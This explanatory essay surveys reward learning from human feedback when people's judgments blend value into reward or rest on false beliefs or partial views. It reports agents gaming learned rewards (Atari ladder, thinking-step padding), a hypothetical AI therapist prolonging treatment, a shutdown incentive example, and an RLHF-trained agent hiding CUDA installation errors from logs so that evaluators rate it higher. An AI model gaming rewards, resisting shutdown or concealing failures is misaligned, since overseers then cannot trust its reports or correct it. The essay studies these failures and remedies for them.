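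Take $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$. A full round takes 102 steps on average, of which 100 are in the common state. It earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step, which is the most any policy can earn. The worst policy goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, which earns −1 per step.

Suppose the proxy gives a reward of 1 at the instrumental goal and is correct everywhere else. Under the proxy, full rounds earn 21/102, or about 0.21 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 1 per step. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore goes to the instrumental goal and never leaves, which is the worst possible result by the person's standard.

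The same thing happens with proxies that fit the definition exactly. With these numbers, the value of the instrumental goal is 18.6 higher than that of the common state, and the value of the terminal goal is 19.8 higher.

| Reward function | Common state | Instrumental goal | Terminal goal | Per step, full rounds | Per step, staying at instrumental goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 20 | 0.19 | −1 |
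| Proxy, β = 0.05 | 0 | −0.02 | 19.99 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| Proxy, β = 0.10 | 0 | 0.96 | 19.98 | 0.21 | 0.96 |
| Proxy, β = 1 | 0 | 18.6 | 19.8 | 0.38 | 18.6 |

As $\beta$ rises past about 0.06, the best policy under the proxy switches from doing exactly what the person wants to doing the worst thing available, with no gradual decline to warn a builder. The switch happens at such a small $\beta$ because the agent can spend at most about 1% of its time at the terminal goal. A reward of 20 there adds only about 0.2 per step, whereas the agent can collect a reward at the instrumental goal on every step. For large $M$ and small $\epsilon$, the tipping point is roughly $1/M + \epsilon$.

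Marklund and colleagues prove that, in this example, any degree of conflation, however slight, leaves the agent stuck at the instrumental goal if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. Their proof uses $M > 9/\beta^2$ and $\epsilon < \beta/3$, which for a 1% mixture means an $M$ above 90,000. These conditions are stricter than necessary, since $M = 200$ and $\epsilon = 0.004$ are already enough. The theorem shows only that a slight mixture is disastrous in some environments.

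### How ordinary reward learning produces the mixture

The standard learner assumes that people choose by partial return. If they actually choose by bootstrapped return, the learned reward includes their expectations about what follows a clip. Marklund and colleagues work this out for single-step clips that start in the same state $s_0$ and end in $s_1$ or $s_1'$. The reward at $s_0$ is the same in both clips, so it cancels, and the person's choice depends only on $V(s_1) - V(s_1')$. The learned reward at $s_0$ cancels too, so the learner sets $\hat r(s_1) - \hat r(s_1')$ equal to that difference. If the comparisons link all the states, directly or through other states, then with unlimited data the learned reward is the person's value function plus a constant.

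In the three-state example, the person would choose a clip that ends at the terminal goal over one that ends at the instrumental goal only about 77% of the time. The terminal goal is 21 better in reward but only 1.2 better in value, because someone at the instrumental goal expects to collect the 20 on the next step anyway. The learner therefore sees two nearly equal prizes, one of which the agent can hold on to forever. A second theorem says that the agent gets stuck whenever

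$$M > \frac{1+\epsilon+\epsilon^2}{1-\epsilon^2}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the right-hand side is about 1.01. The task is worth doing only if $M$ is above 1, so the failure occurs in almost every case where it is worth doing.

The theorem assumes the person's values are exactly right, so recruiting better-informed people cannot solve the problem. False beliefs add further error, because the learner copies any value function into the reward, even a mistaken one, as the appendix proves. Correct values at least put the misplaced reward on states that lead to the goal, while mistaken values can put it on a dead end, such as the cell beside the wall in the treasure grid.

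The outcome also depends on how people choose. When people's beliefs are correct, treating advantages as rewards leaves the best policies unchanged. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* offers this as a possible reason why the partial-return formula often works despite describing people poorly. Waiting at the instrumental goal has an advantage of about −1.2, so an agent that treats advantages as rewards would move on. Marklund and colleagues add that agents in the same study did badly on a set of tasks when the learned reward only approximated the advantages. They also expect, but don't prove, that longer clips would produce a blend of reward and value, with the same severe result.

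### Evidence from trained agents

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues describe the best-known case of an agent stuck pursuing a means rather than the end. They trained agents on nine Atari games, using a partial-return reward model fitted to comparisons of clips about 1.7 seconds long. They normally kept collecting comparisons while the agent learned, but in one experiment they froze the reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the learned reward rose during training while the game score collapsed.

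In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues point to a video in which the agent stays at the top of the ladder, and the learned reward is high when it moves up. In Private Eye, the agent paces below a window where a suspect is hiding. Sometimes it jumps and misses. Marklund and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, in which the learned reward is given for almost catching the suspect.

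The ladder shows what an agent does with a reward that arrives too early, but it is weak evidence that human expectations put the reward there. *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Van Roy (2025), presents it as the result of choices made by people. But most of the Atari experiments used a program that compared clips by the true game reward, and the frozen models seem to come from those runs, because Ibarz and colleagues picked the best of several runs and had only one run with human labels to choose from. The program compared only the points in each clip, so its choices could not reflect expectations about what would happen next. Ibarz and colleagues suggest instead that the models learned the timing of rewards only coarsely and agents exploited the imprecision.

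The runs with human labels are more informative on that point. The labellers were contractors told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. In Pong and Breakout they prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they punished deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. They also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, which created "reward pits" where it repeated fruitless behaviour. Ordinary labelling mistakes, at a rate of 5% to 10%, caused some of the poor results in that game.

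Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when the feedback was frozen. With continuing feedback, people could mark the behaviour down once it became common. This defence is practical, but it depends on people noticing that the agent has stopped making progress.

Similar failures occur in current language models that receive a reward for each step. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a model trained on summed step rewards that learned to produce thinking steps instead of solutions, because the thinking steps scored higher. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026) describes a model trained to edit film trailers, with another model scoring every turn. When the weight on these scores stayed fixed, the scores kept rising while the agent reasoned excessively, made redundant tool calls and completed fewer tasks. Reducing the weight to zero partway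 through training gave an overall result of 0.447, against 0.413 for training on the finished work alone. Because the scores came from a model rather than from people's choices, these cases show the danger of rewarding steps but not how human beliefs get into a reward.

### When to suspect trouble

Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that together make an environment sensitive. First, it has high-reward states that the agent cannot visit often. Second, it has high-value states that the agent can visit often but whose true reward is well below average. In Montezuma's Revenge, for instance, completing the level ends the game, but the agent can reach the top of the ladder any number of times.

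Their other examples are hypothetical. In one, an AI therapist treats people with obsessive-compulsive disorder by asking them to resist a compulsion, such as handwashing, for a minute at first and then for longer. A reward learned from comparisons of professional transcripts is likely to favour those short early successes. A cured patient leaves and brings no further reward, so the therapist earns the most reward by inducing short abstentions forever. Marklund and colleagues accept that a provider would notice and fix this, but they worry that the next instrumental goal would need its own fix.

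In their shutdown example, a person wants an agent to shut down, so steps toward shutdown have value. An agent rewarded for those steps has a reason to stay on and keep taking them. This is stranger than the familiar worry that an agent avoids shutdown because it needs to be running to achieve some other goal.

The theorem about slight conflation applies only to the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues leave to future work a general theorem about environments that meet both conditions. They also expect their definition to be too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact weighted average of reward and value. Meeting both conditions is therefore a reason to test a learned reward, but it does not prove that the reward will fail.

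### Running the check

A designer can first check whether the agent would get more learned reward per step by never finishing the task. To do this, the designer finds the loops (single states or short cycles) where the agent could remain without finishing, and calculates the average learned reward per step in each. The designer then compares these with the average over a full run, including the time it takes to return to where the next run can start. In the three-state example with a proxy reward of 1, the loop averages 1 per step and the full run averages 0.21, so the learned reward fails this check.

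Nobody can list every loop in a large environment, but a designer can find some of them by training an agent. The designer freezes the reward model, trains a fresh agent on it for longer than usual, and tracks a result that the reward model does not influence, such as levels completed or patients cured. If the learned reward rises while that result falls, the agent has found something that earns more reward than doing the task.

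That result could come from value leaking into the reward or from some other flaw in the reward. Comparing clips that end in the same state is a more specific test because, as Marklund and Van Roy note, the value term cancels. Suppose one clip goes straight from the instrumental goal to the terminal goal, and another waits five steps first. The direct clip's true reward is 5 higher, so the person picks it about 99% of the time. A proxy that gives 1 at the instrumental goal predicts that the person will pick the waiting clip about 99% of the time. A designer can keep such pairs out of the training data and check how well the learned reward predicts people's choices on them.

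To look for false beliefs, the designer can collect comparisons from the same people before and after telling them a relevant fact, and fit a reward to each set. The fact should change what people expect, but usually not what they value in itself. If the fitted reward changes, the first one probably included some of what people believed. An unchanged reward is weaker evidence, because a reward that includes the value of means would also stay the same if people's beliefs about those means were already correct.

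If a reward fails, the designer can refit it with a separate value term or reward changes in progress instead of progress itself. In the three-state example, with value as the measure of progress, the second remedy means the agent would gain 18.6 on reaching the instrumental goal and 1.2 on reaching the terminal goal, then lose 19.8 on returning to the common state. These changes sum to zero over a full round, and waiting also earns zero. Adding them to the true reward leaves full rounds at 0.19 and waiting at −1, so the best policy is unchanged. This works even if the values are wrong, because the agent loses whatever it gained on entering a state by the time it completes the round. Marklund and colleagues credit the method to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell.

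The question matters for current robots because developers use learned estimates of task progress as reward functions, as the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) describes. *Event2Reward* (2026) applies the remedy by adding the discounted change in predicted progress to the environment's own reward. In *ViStep-RL*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that gathers evidence from images. Its task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points higher when they rewarded changes in progress than when they rewarded accumulated progress at every step.

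The remedy adds rewards for changes in progress to a reward for the terminal goal, so it needs a trustworthy reward for that goal. In a task that never ends, changes in progress average to zero under every policy. Rewarding them alone would therefore remove the trap but give the agent no reason to prefer the terminal goal.

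## Estimating a person's beliefs and preferences together

One way to get a trustworthy reward for the terminal goal is to estimate the person's beliefs at the same time. The bootstrapped return separates goals from beliefs more cheaply, but it does not identify the false belief, so the agent can't predict the person's next mistake or know which fact to point out. It also fails with people who judge decisions by what they wrongly expected to happen. In joint inference, the agent considers pairs of goals and beliefs and gives the most weight to pairs that would make the person's behaviour sensible:

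$$P(r,b \mid a) \;\propto\; P(a \mid r,b)\,P(r)\,P(b)$$

Here $a$ is the observed behaviour, $r$ is a possible reward function and $b$ is a possible set of beliefs. The priors $P(r)$ and $P(b)$ are the probabilities assigned to each before the behaviour was observed. The likelihood $P(a \mid r,b)$ is the chance that someone with that reward function and those beliefs would act this way. Researchers often calculate it with the Boltzmann rule, using the person's own probabilities.

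Cognitive scientists developed this approach, called Bayesian inverse planning, as a theory of how people understand each other. According to *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), the observer infers a person's beliefs and desires from their actions by reversing its own process for turning beliefs and desires into actions.

### A detour with two explanations

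Suppose a woman is walking to lunch. Two roads lead to a vegetarian café, a short one that goes straight there and a long one that passes a noodle shop. She takes the long road, finds the noodle shop closed and eats at the café. She may enjoy the long road, or she may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed.

The numbers here are illustrative. She takes the long road 90% of the time if it suits her goals and beliefs, and 10% of the time otherwise. The posterior is the probability of each explanation after the agent sees which road she takes.

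| What she wants | What she thinks about the noodle shop | Prior | Chance of taking the long road | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noodles | open | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.43 |
| Noodles | closed | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| The café, by the quickest way | open | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| The café, by the quickest way | closed | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| The café, and a walk on the long road | open | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.21 |
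| The café, and a walk on the long road | closed | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.21 |

The agent now assigns a 48% probability to her preferring noodles and 43% to her enjoying the long road. It has also raised the probability that she thought the shop was open from 50% to 69%. A learner that assumes she knows the shop is closed would use only the rows marked "closed". It would assign a 69% probability to her enjoying the long road, and if it planned her walks, it would keep sending her that way.

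Her next walk is more informative, because she has now seen that the shop is closed. If she takes the short road, the probability that she wanted noodles rises to 77%. If she takes the long road again, the probability that she enjoys it rises to 87%. If she had never noticed that the shop was closed, more detours would have left the two explanations equally likely, because she would take the long road 90% of the time either to get noodles from a shop she thought was open or because she enjoyed the road.

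### Comparing the inference with human judges

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman built a fuller version of this calculation in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. Their model of a person includes a utility for each restaurant, beliefs about which ones are open, a noise level and a possible weakness for nearby rewards. Some people in the model foresee that they will give in to temptation, and others don't. So another possible explanation for a detour is that the walker wants to avoid passing a doughnut shop.

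In their version of the closed noodle shop, the algorithm inferred a relation between the walker's beliefs and her tastes. If she was confident that the shop was open, her route made most sense if she liked noodles a lot. If she did not think it was open, her route was no evidence of how much she liked them.

The walkers were invented and had no true preferences to check against, so Evans and colleagues compared the algorithm with human judges. They assumed that people are good at inferring preferences in simple, familiar settings. In one experiment, they told 120 people that the walker knew which places were open and showed them two earlier trips to the café. These judges rated temptation as the best explanation. Other judges received neither piece of information and wrote their own explanations. In their answers, false beliefs and plain preferences ranked above temptation, and the algorithm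 had the same top three explanations.

In a third experiment, the walker went to the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The algorithm gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human judges thought she did. The judges' figure had a margin of error of 7 points, so it is compatible with an even split. Agreement with people is a limited test, because an algorithm that reasons as people do will share their errors. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority for later work.

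### Learning the beliefs first

If an agent already knows what a person is trying to do in some tasks, it can use those tasks to learn only the person's beliefs. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) assume in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* that people choose actions by the Boltzmann rule, with action values $Q$ that depend on the dynamics $\tilde P$ they believe in.

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the person's believed dynamics $\tilde P$ match the true dynamics, and solves for the reward $r$. Reddy and colleagues do the reverse on their training tasks, where they know $r$ and solve for $\tilde P$. Their algorithm fits separate action values $Q$ for each task and a single $\tilde P$ for all of them. It chooses the combination that makes the recorded actions most likely, with a penalty when the action values do not follow from $\tilde P$. The algorithm has to infer $\tilde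 P$ from the person's actions because the observed transitions reveal only the true dynamics.

Observing one task is not enough, because if the only task is to reach a treasure, the learner can explain any button press by supposing that the person thinks that button leads straight to the treasure. A second task with the treasure somewhere else makes that explanation much harder to maintain. Reddy and colleagues also tried limiting the beliefs the learner could consider. They let the person be wrong about which button does what, but required each expected result to be one that some button could really produce. This limit made the estimates more accurate when the person's beliefs were close to the truth.

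To assist the person, the agent works out where the person expects an action to lead and picks the real action that comes closest to that:

$$a_t = \arg\min_a D_{KL}\big(\tilde P(\cdot \mid s_t,a^h_t)\,\big\|\,P(\cdot \mid s_t,a)\big)$$

Here $a^h_t$ is the person's action and $D_{KL}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ. If Fred reaches for box A, he expects a 90% chance of a diamond. Box B comes closest to offering that, so the agent hands him box B (provided the state records only whether he has the diamond). To do this, the agent needs to know what Fred expects to happen next, but not his reward.

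In simulations, the method recovered badly mistaken beliefs, and more training tasks made it more accurate. A standard algorithm that assumed correct beliefs failed to learn the rewards of mistaken demonstrators, but succeeded when it used the dynamics that Reddy and colleagues had estimated. They also tried a variant of Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics (SERD), which did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

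They then tested the method on 12 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the nine possible landing sites served as a task with a known goal. Players crashed often, as though they underestimated gravity, and the algorithm found that their actions would have made more sense in a slower game. With assistance, their success rate rose significantly and they crashed less. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

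This is good evidence that the correction helps, but weaker evidence that the players had false beliefs. The assisted spacecraft moved 30% more slowly on average, which would also help someone who understood the game but reacted too slowly. Reddy and colleagues note that people who know the real dynamics may still plan with a simplified version because the full calculation is too hard. The reason for a player's mistakes may not matter to an agent that only assists, but it does matter to one that plans to correct the player's beliefs, because explaining gravity to a slow player won't make them react faster.

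The researchers also assume that beliefs stay fixed while the agent learns them. In tasks with continuous movement, they described the dynamics with at most seven numbers. They say larger models would need stronger ways to rule out false explanations.

### Learning both from ratings

People who can't demonstrate a task may still be able to rate a robot's attempts. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that avoids the living room because it gets stuck on hardwood. An owner who doesn't know this gives it a low rating for missing a room. A learner that assumes the owner knows could misread that rating as a preference about floors.

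Their method, GeReL, estimates the reward and the beliefs from ratings alone. It assumes that the person imagines the best policy for the robot, given their own goals and beliefs, and rates the robot by how well its actions match:

$$\text{rating} = \gamma_{\max}\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\tilde\pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Big)^{1/n}$$

Here $\gamma_{\max}$ is the highest possible rating and $\tilde\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the imagined policy gives to the robot's $i$-th action. On a scale that goes up to 5, a robot whose three actions have probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 gets a 2. The rating depends on the robot's actions rather than on where it ended up, so GeReL is meant for people who judge the robot's decisions based on false beliefs.

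The robot first produces random runs for the person to rate. GeReL starts with one probability distribution over rewards and another over beliefs. The reward is a weighted sum of features, with a normal distribution over the weights. The beliefs are a set of next-state probabilities for every state and action. GeReL draws a batch of guesses from these distributions, each pairing a reward with a full set of beliefs. For each guess, it computes the policy that a person with that reward and those beliefs would expect, and from that the ratings they would give. It then shifts both distributions toward guesses that predicted the real ratings well and were plausible to begin with. It repeats this with new batches until the distributions settle.

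Gong and Zhang first tried this on a 7-by-7 grid with a reward in one corner and a penalty in another. In one test, simulated people thought the robot's "up" and "down" actions were reversed. In another, they were wrong about all four directions. The table gives the distance between the learned rewards and the true ones, so lower is better.

| Method | Up and down reversed | All four directions wrong |
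|---|---|---|
| GeReL | 12.17 | 12.61 |
| SERD, adapted to ratings | 16.43 | 17.62 |
| GeReL, assuming correct beliefs | 26.72 | 23.96 |
| Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assuming correct beliefs | 23.32 | 28.02 |

The methods that assumed correct beliefs learned roughly the opposite of the true preferences. For example, if the reward is at the bottom, a person who thinks the controls are reversed gives high ratings to "up". A method that assumes the person understands the controls infers that the reward is at the top. GeReL about halved the error, but the simulated people gave ratings by the same formula that GeReL assumes.

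The second study used real people and a simulated robot that fetches coffee. When it rains, the robot can use an umbrella to stay dry, but it may then spill the coffee. Participants rated seven runs by either a humanoid or a plainer mobile robot, with 12 valid responses for each. The researchers had made the humanoid less likely than the mobile robot to spill while holding an umbrella, but participants expected the opposite. On a five-point scale, they rated the added risk of a spill at 3.58 for the humanoid and 2.92 for the mobile robot. They also cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 versus 2.83).

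GeReL recovered both differences from the ratings. The version that assumed correct beliefs got the preference backwards, estimating that people cared more about the mobile robot getting wet. Gong and Zhang don't explain the reversal in detail, but a likely reason is that people who feared a spill were less keen on the umbrella. With the umbrella modeled as safe, their reluctance would be attributed to not minding the robot getting wet.

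The study is small, and the differences between the two groups only just reached significance (p = 0.047 for the belief and 0.027 for the preference). The study compares group averages, so it doesn't show how accurately GeReL estimates any one person's belief or preference.

### Why behaviour alone does not settle the split

GeReL's results depend on its assumptions about how people rate. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that some such assumption is unavoidable. It divides a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and false beliefs. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward is.

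Fred may take box A regardless of what he wants. He may love box A for itself and choose what he likes best, or hate it and always choose what he likes least. More observations of the same kind can't rule out these explanations, because the result holds even if the agent knows exactly what the person would do in every state.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour won't pick out the realistic one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The three strange accounts of Fred are barely longer than such a description, while a realistic account of his goals and errors is a good deal longer. Simplicity also can't distinguish someone who maximises a reward from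 someone who minimises its negative. The argument depends on the programming language, and they make it only for "reasonable" ones. They conclude that the agent needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the reward or the planner that it can't learn from observation.

Gong and Zhang reply that this result applies only if the planner is unknown. GeReL assumes that people plan well given what they believe, which fixes the planner and leaves only their goals and beliefs to infer. Gong and Zhang concede that more than one combination of goals and beliefs may still fit a person's behavior.

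The reply rules out the Fred who always chooses what he likes least, but false beliefs can make many different rewards fit the same behaviour, much as a strange planner did. If a reward depends only on the state and is not the same everywhere, then any behaviour is optimal for a person who believes that whatever they actually do leads to the best state and that every other action leads to the worst one. Reddy and colleagues had the same problem with a single task. Assuming that people are rational is therefore not enough to identify their preferences without some limit on what they might believe.

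### Assumptions and data that help

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well a learner can infer a person's biases and preferences under mild assumptions. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A learner that assumes she is biased toward short-term rewards might conclude that she enjoys late nights of writing. To avoid committing to one bias in advance, the researchers trained a neural network to imitate how the person plans.

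In one study, researchers assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They then either used known goals for some of the tasks or assumed that the person is close to optimal. In the second case, they trained the network on simulated optimal behaviour and then adjusted it to fit the person. The tests used 12 kinds of simulated walkers on 14-by-14 grids. Some walkers were over- or underconfident about whether their moves would work. The scores are the share of the available reward that an agent earned when it planned with the reward it had inferred.

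| Assumption about the walker | Average share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| Always optimal | 67% |
| Boltzmann rule | 80% |
| Learned planner, with known goals for 7,000 of 8,000 tasks | 90% |
| Learned planner, starting from optimal behaviour | 86% |
| Learned planner, with neither | 3% |

The last row supports Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. For optimal walkers, the network in that row predicted moves on new grids with 72% accuracy, compared with 64% for the network that started from optimal behaviour. Yet the reward it inferred was almost useless, so anyone choosing between the two networks by predictive accuracy would pick the wrong one.

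Learning the planner also had a drawback, because the network could plan only approximately. When the walkers were overconfident, the agent earned 97.5% of the reward with an exact planner that assumed correct beliefs, compared with 82% and 87% with the two learned planners that used extra assumptions. The walkers' mild errors about the odds did little harm in these grids, perhaps because most walkers still reached the best square. But when the overconfident walkers also chose with some randomness, the agent earned only 9% with the exact planner, compared with 79% and 86% with the learned ones. Shah and colleagues suggest combining some built-in knowledge of human biases with learning from data.

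People building these systems would probably benefit most from adding tasks where the goal is known, such as landing between two flags. Asking people what they expect to happen can also help. Gong and Zhang did this before collecting ratings, but used the answers only to check GeReL. Direct questions work less well for beliefs that people can't easily put into words, such as how strongly a thruster pushes.

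A change in the person's beliefs also helps, as in the noodle shop example. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches someone still learning to act well. In one version, the learner's average shortfall from the best fixed strategy shrinks toward zero. In another, their behaviour approaches the Boltzmann rule with correct values. The researchers prove guarantees for some ways of inferring the reward and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible. These models suit false beliefs that experience corrects, but someone who never sees the closed shop may go on making the same detour.

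Considering a range of possible rewards is sensible, but it doesn't replace these assumptions. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, argues that uncertainty about the reward protects an agent from accidental patterns in its data but not from systematically biased feedback, which still leads to wrong conclusions. In the noodle example, the learner that ignored false beliefs also considered several possible tastes, and still favoured the wrong one.

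### Using language models to infer beliefs

People often agree about who is being irrational, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share normative assumptions. Language models are a plausible source of these assumptions because they learn from so much human writing. Dragan thinks that models may already have learned much of what people care about, but that developers lack a reliable way to turn this knowledge into a training target. One of Dragan's examples involves a plan to make people merely think they are happy. A model rejected the plan when it had to explain its answer, but accepted it when it had to answer only yes or no.

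A more limited use of a language model is to supply one part of the calculation. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses one to estimate how likely each action would be for a person with a given goal and belief. The method then adds up the evidence over the whole sequence of actions and chooses the explanation with the highest total. This avoids writing a planner by hand for every situation, but choosing only one explanation can hide uncertainty. Three explanations of the noodle detour each give it a probability of 0.9, yet they differ on what the woman wants.

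*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) examines how language models recognise false beliefs, mainly using the open-weight model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The researchers found that one group of components in the model's middle layers tracks whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, and a separate group in later layers retrieves the answer. Much of this machinery does not appear to be specific to minds, and the comparison tasks included photographs that no longer match the scene. The researchers leave open whether the model also has machinery specifically for beliefs.

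Noticing that a person's belief differs from the facts helps with joint inference, but it is not enough. In classic false-belief tests, readers are told what the character did and did not see. An agent watching someone walk to lunch has to infer this from the person's route, and then infer what the person wanted.

### When the agent is wrong about the world

When an agent infers a person's beliefs and preferences together, it treats any gap between the person's apparent beliefs and its own model of the world as the person's error. If the noodle shop has reopened and the agent doesn't know, it may conclude that a woman who correctly believes the shop is open is mistaken.

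*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, published in June 2026, analyses a related case. The people in its model judge by the true dynamics, but the learner can't see the full state of the world and reconstructs it with an imperfect model. If $N$ is the number of comparisons and $\epsilon$ bounds the average error in the reconstructed states, the bound on the error in the learned reward behaves roughly like

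$$\frac{c_1}{\sqrt N}+c_2\sqrt{\epsilon}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the problem. Four times as many comparisons halve the first term but do not directly reduce the second. To shrink that, the learner needs a better model of the world, for instance from recordings of actions and what followed them. This is an upper limit on the error, so the actual error may be smaller.

The result also requires that the world and the observations keep the learner's mistakes from building up over time. Because the people in the model have no false beliefs, the result does not show how well a learner could separate their errors from its own. A method such as GeReL has to separate them, and Gong and Zhang gave it the robot's true dynamics in their tests.

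### Goals about things that do not exist

The methods so far assume that the person and the agent describe the world with the same states, and disagree only about what is likely. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) considers what happens when this assumption fails. People care about many things that they infer rather than observe, such as whether a stranger is happy. Wentworth calls these latent variables in the person's model of the world. Someone who values the happiness of ghosts wants the ghosts to be happy, and does not merely want to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it isn't clear what the agent should do.

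With Fred, the agent could keep his reward function and replace his beliefs with the facts, because diamonds and boxes exist in both his model of the world and an accurate one. But if a person values the happiness of ghosts, an accurate model has no variable for it, so the agent can't evaluate that part of the reward function. If the agent uses the person's model instead, it will make bad predictions.

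Many goals do not have this problem. Wentworth points out that "tree" refers to a pattern that even an alien with a very different model of the world could recognise, because seeing one tree helps to predict others. He states but does not solve the general problem of determining when something in a person's model corresponds to something real, and what it corresponds to.

Behaviour also can't reveal every preference, even when a person is perfectly rational. People can care about the happiness of strangers their actions will never affect. Their choices then carry no information about how much they care, so no model of their planning could recover it.

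Joint inference can still help with some mistaken goals. Suppose a woman leaves food out for her grandmother's ghost. She may want to feed the ghost, but she may also want to honour her grandmother or keep up a family custom. If she stopped believing in ghosts, an agent could learn whether she had another reason by seeing whether she still left food out. Few agents will see that happen, so in practice an agent would have to ask her what she would do, and she may not know.

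## Learning from people who see only part of what the agent does

People can also be wrong about what an agent has already done. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall a 2017 case in which researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching video sometimes believed the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they rated the wrong behaviour highly.

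These evaluators may have understood how hands and balls work, but they were wrong about whether a grasp had taken place. The methods in the earlier sections offer little protection against that kind of mistake. For example, the value term in the bootstrapped return accounts for mistaken expectations about what follows a clip, but the method still relies on the person having seen the clip correctly. If hovering in front of the ball looks like grasping it, the learner assigns the reward for grasping to hovering. *RLHS* (2025) treats the two kinds of mistake together, arguing that RLHF goes wrong more generally when people are very uncertain about what they are seeing or what will come of it.

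### What the agent learns to maximise

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what a standard RLHF learner does with such judgments. The agent passes through a sequence of states $\vec s$ with a true return $G(\vec s)$, the total reward by the person's own reward function. The person sees only observations $\vec o = O(\vec s)$, such as a log file, and several state sequences can produce the same log. The person's belief $B(\vec s \mid \vec o)$ gives the probability that each sequence is what really happened. They judge the log by the return they expect under this belief:

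$$G_B(\vec o)=\sum_{\vec s} B(\vec s\mid \vec o)\,G(\vec s)$$

The gap between two logs' scores sets the probability of each choice, by the same formula as for clips. The learner also uses this formula, but it assumes that the person saw the states. Each choice probability corresponds to exactly one gap in return. With unlimited data, the learned gap between two state sequences therefore equals the gap between the returns the person believed in. Up to a constant, the learner ends up with

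$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)=G_B(O(\vec s))$$

Training then favours the policy with the highest average of this quantity, $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[G_{\text{obs}}]$, whereas the person would want the highest average true return, $J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[G]$. So the agent learns to produce observations that look good to this particular person. This is harmless when the best way to look good is to do the job well. The same result holds for direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

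### A hidden error message

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs them. The drivers are worth 1 to the person, a working CUDA installation is worth 10 and a failed one is worth −5. The agent can add a suffix to its command that throws away error messages, so a failure leaves no trace in the log. A failure hidden this way is worth −6 to the person.

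If a log mentions only the drivers, either the agent stopped there, or it tried CUDA, failed and hid the error. Suppose the person thinks these two explanations are equally likely.

| What happened | What the log shows | True return | Return the person believes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers only | drivers installed | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA installed | drivers and CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error logged | drivers installed, CUDA error | −4 | −4 |
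| CUDA failed, error hidden | drivers installed | −5 | −2 |

The −2 is the average of 1 and −5. A hidden failure is 1 worse than a visible one but looks 2 better. If the installation works half the time, the three sensible policies compare as follows.

| Policy after installing the drivers | True expected return, $J$ | Believed expected return, $J_{\text{obs}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
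| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

The person would be best served by an agent that tries CUDA and logs any errors, but training selects the one that hides them. Write $p_H$ for the person's suspicion, the probability they give to a hidden failure when the log mentions only the drivers, and $r$ for the extra cost of hiding. Hiding wins whenever

$$p_H < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

With $r = 1$ the threshold is 83%, so someone who is 80% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure would still train the agent to hide its failures. Lang and colleagues trained agents on a simulated person's choices for a range of values of $p_H$ and $r$, and the agents' behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts.

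### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

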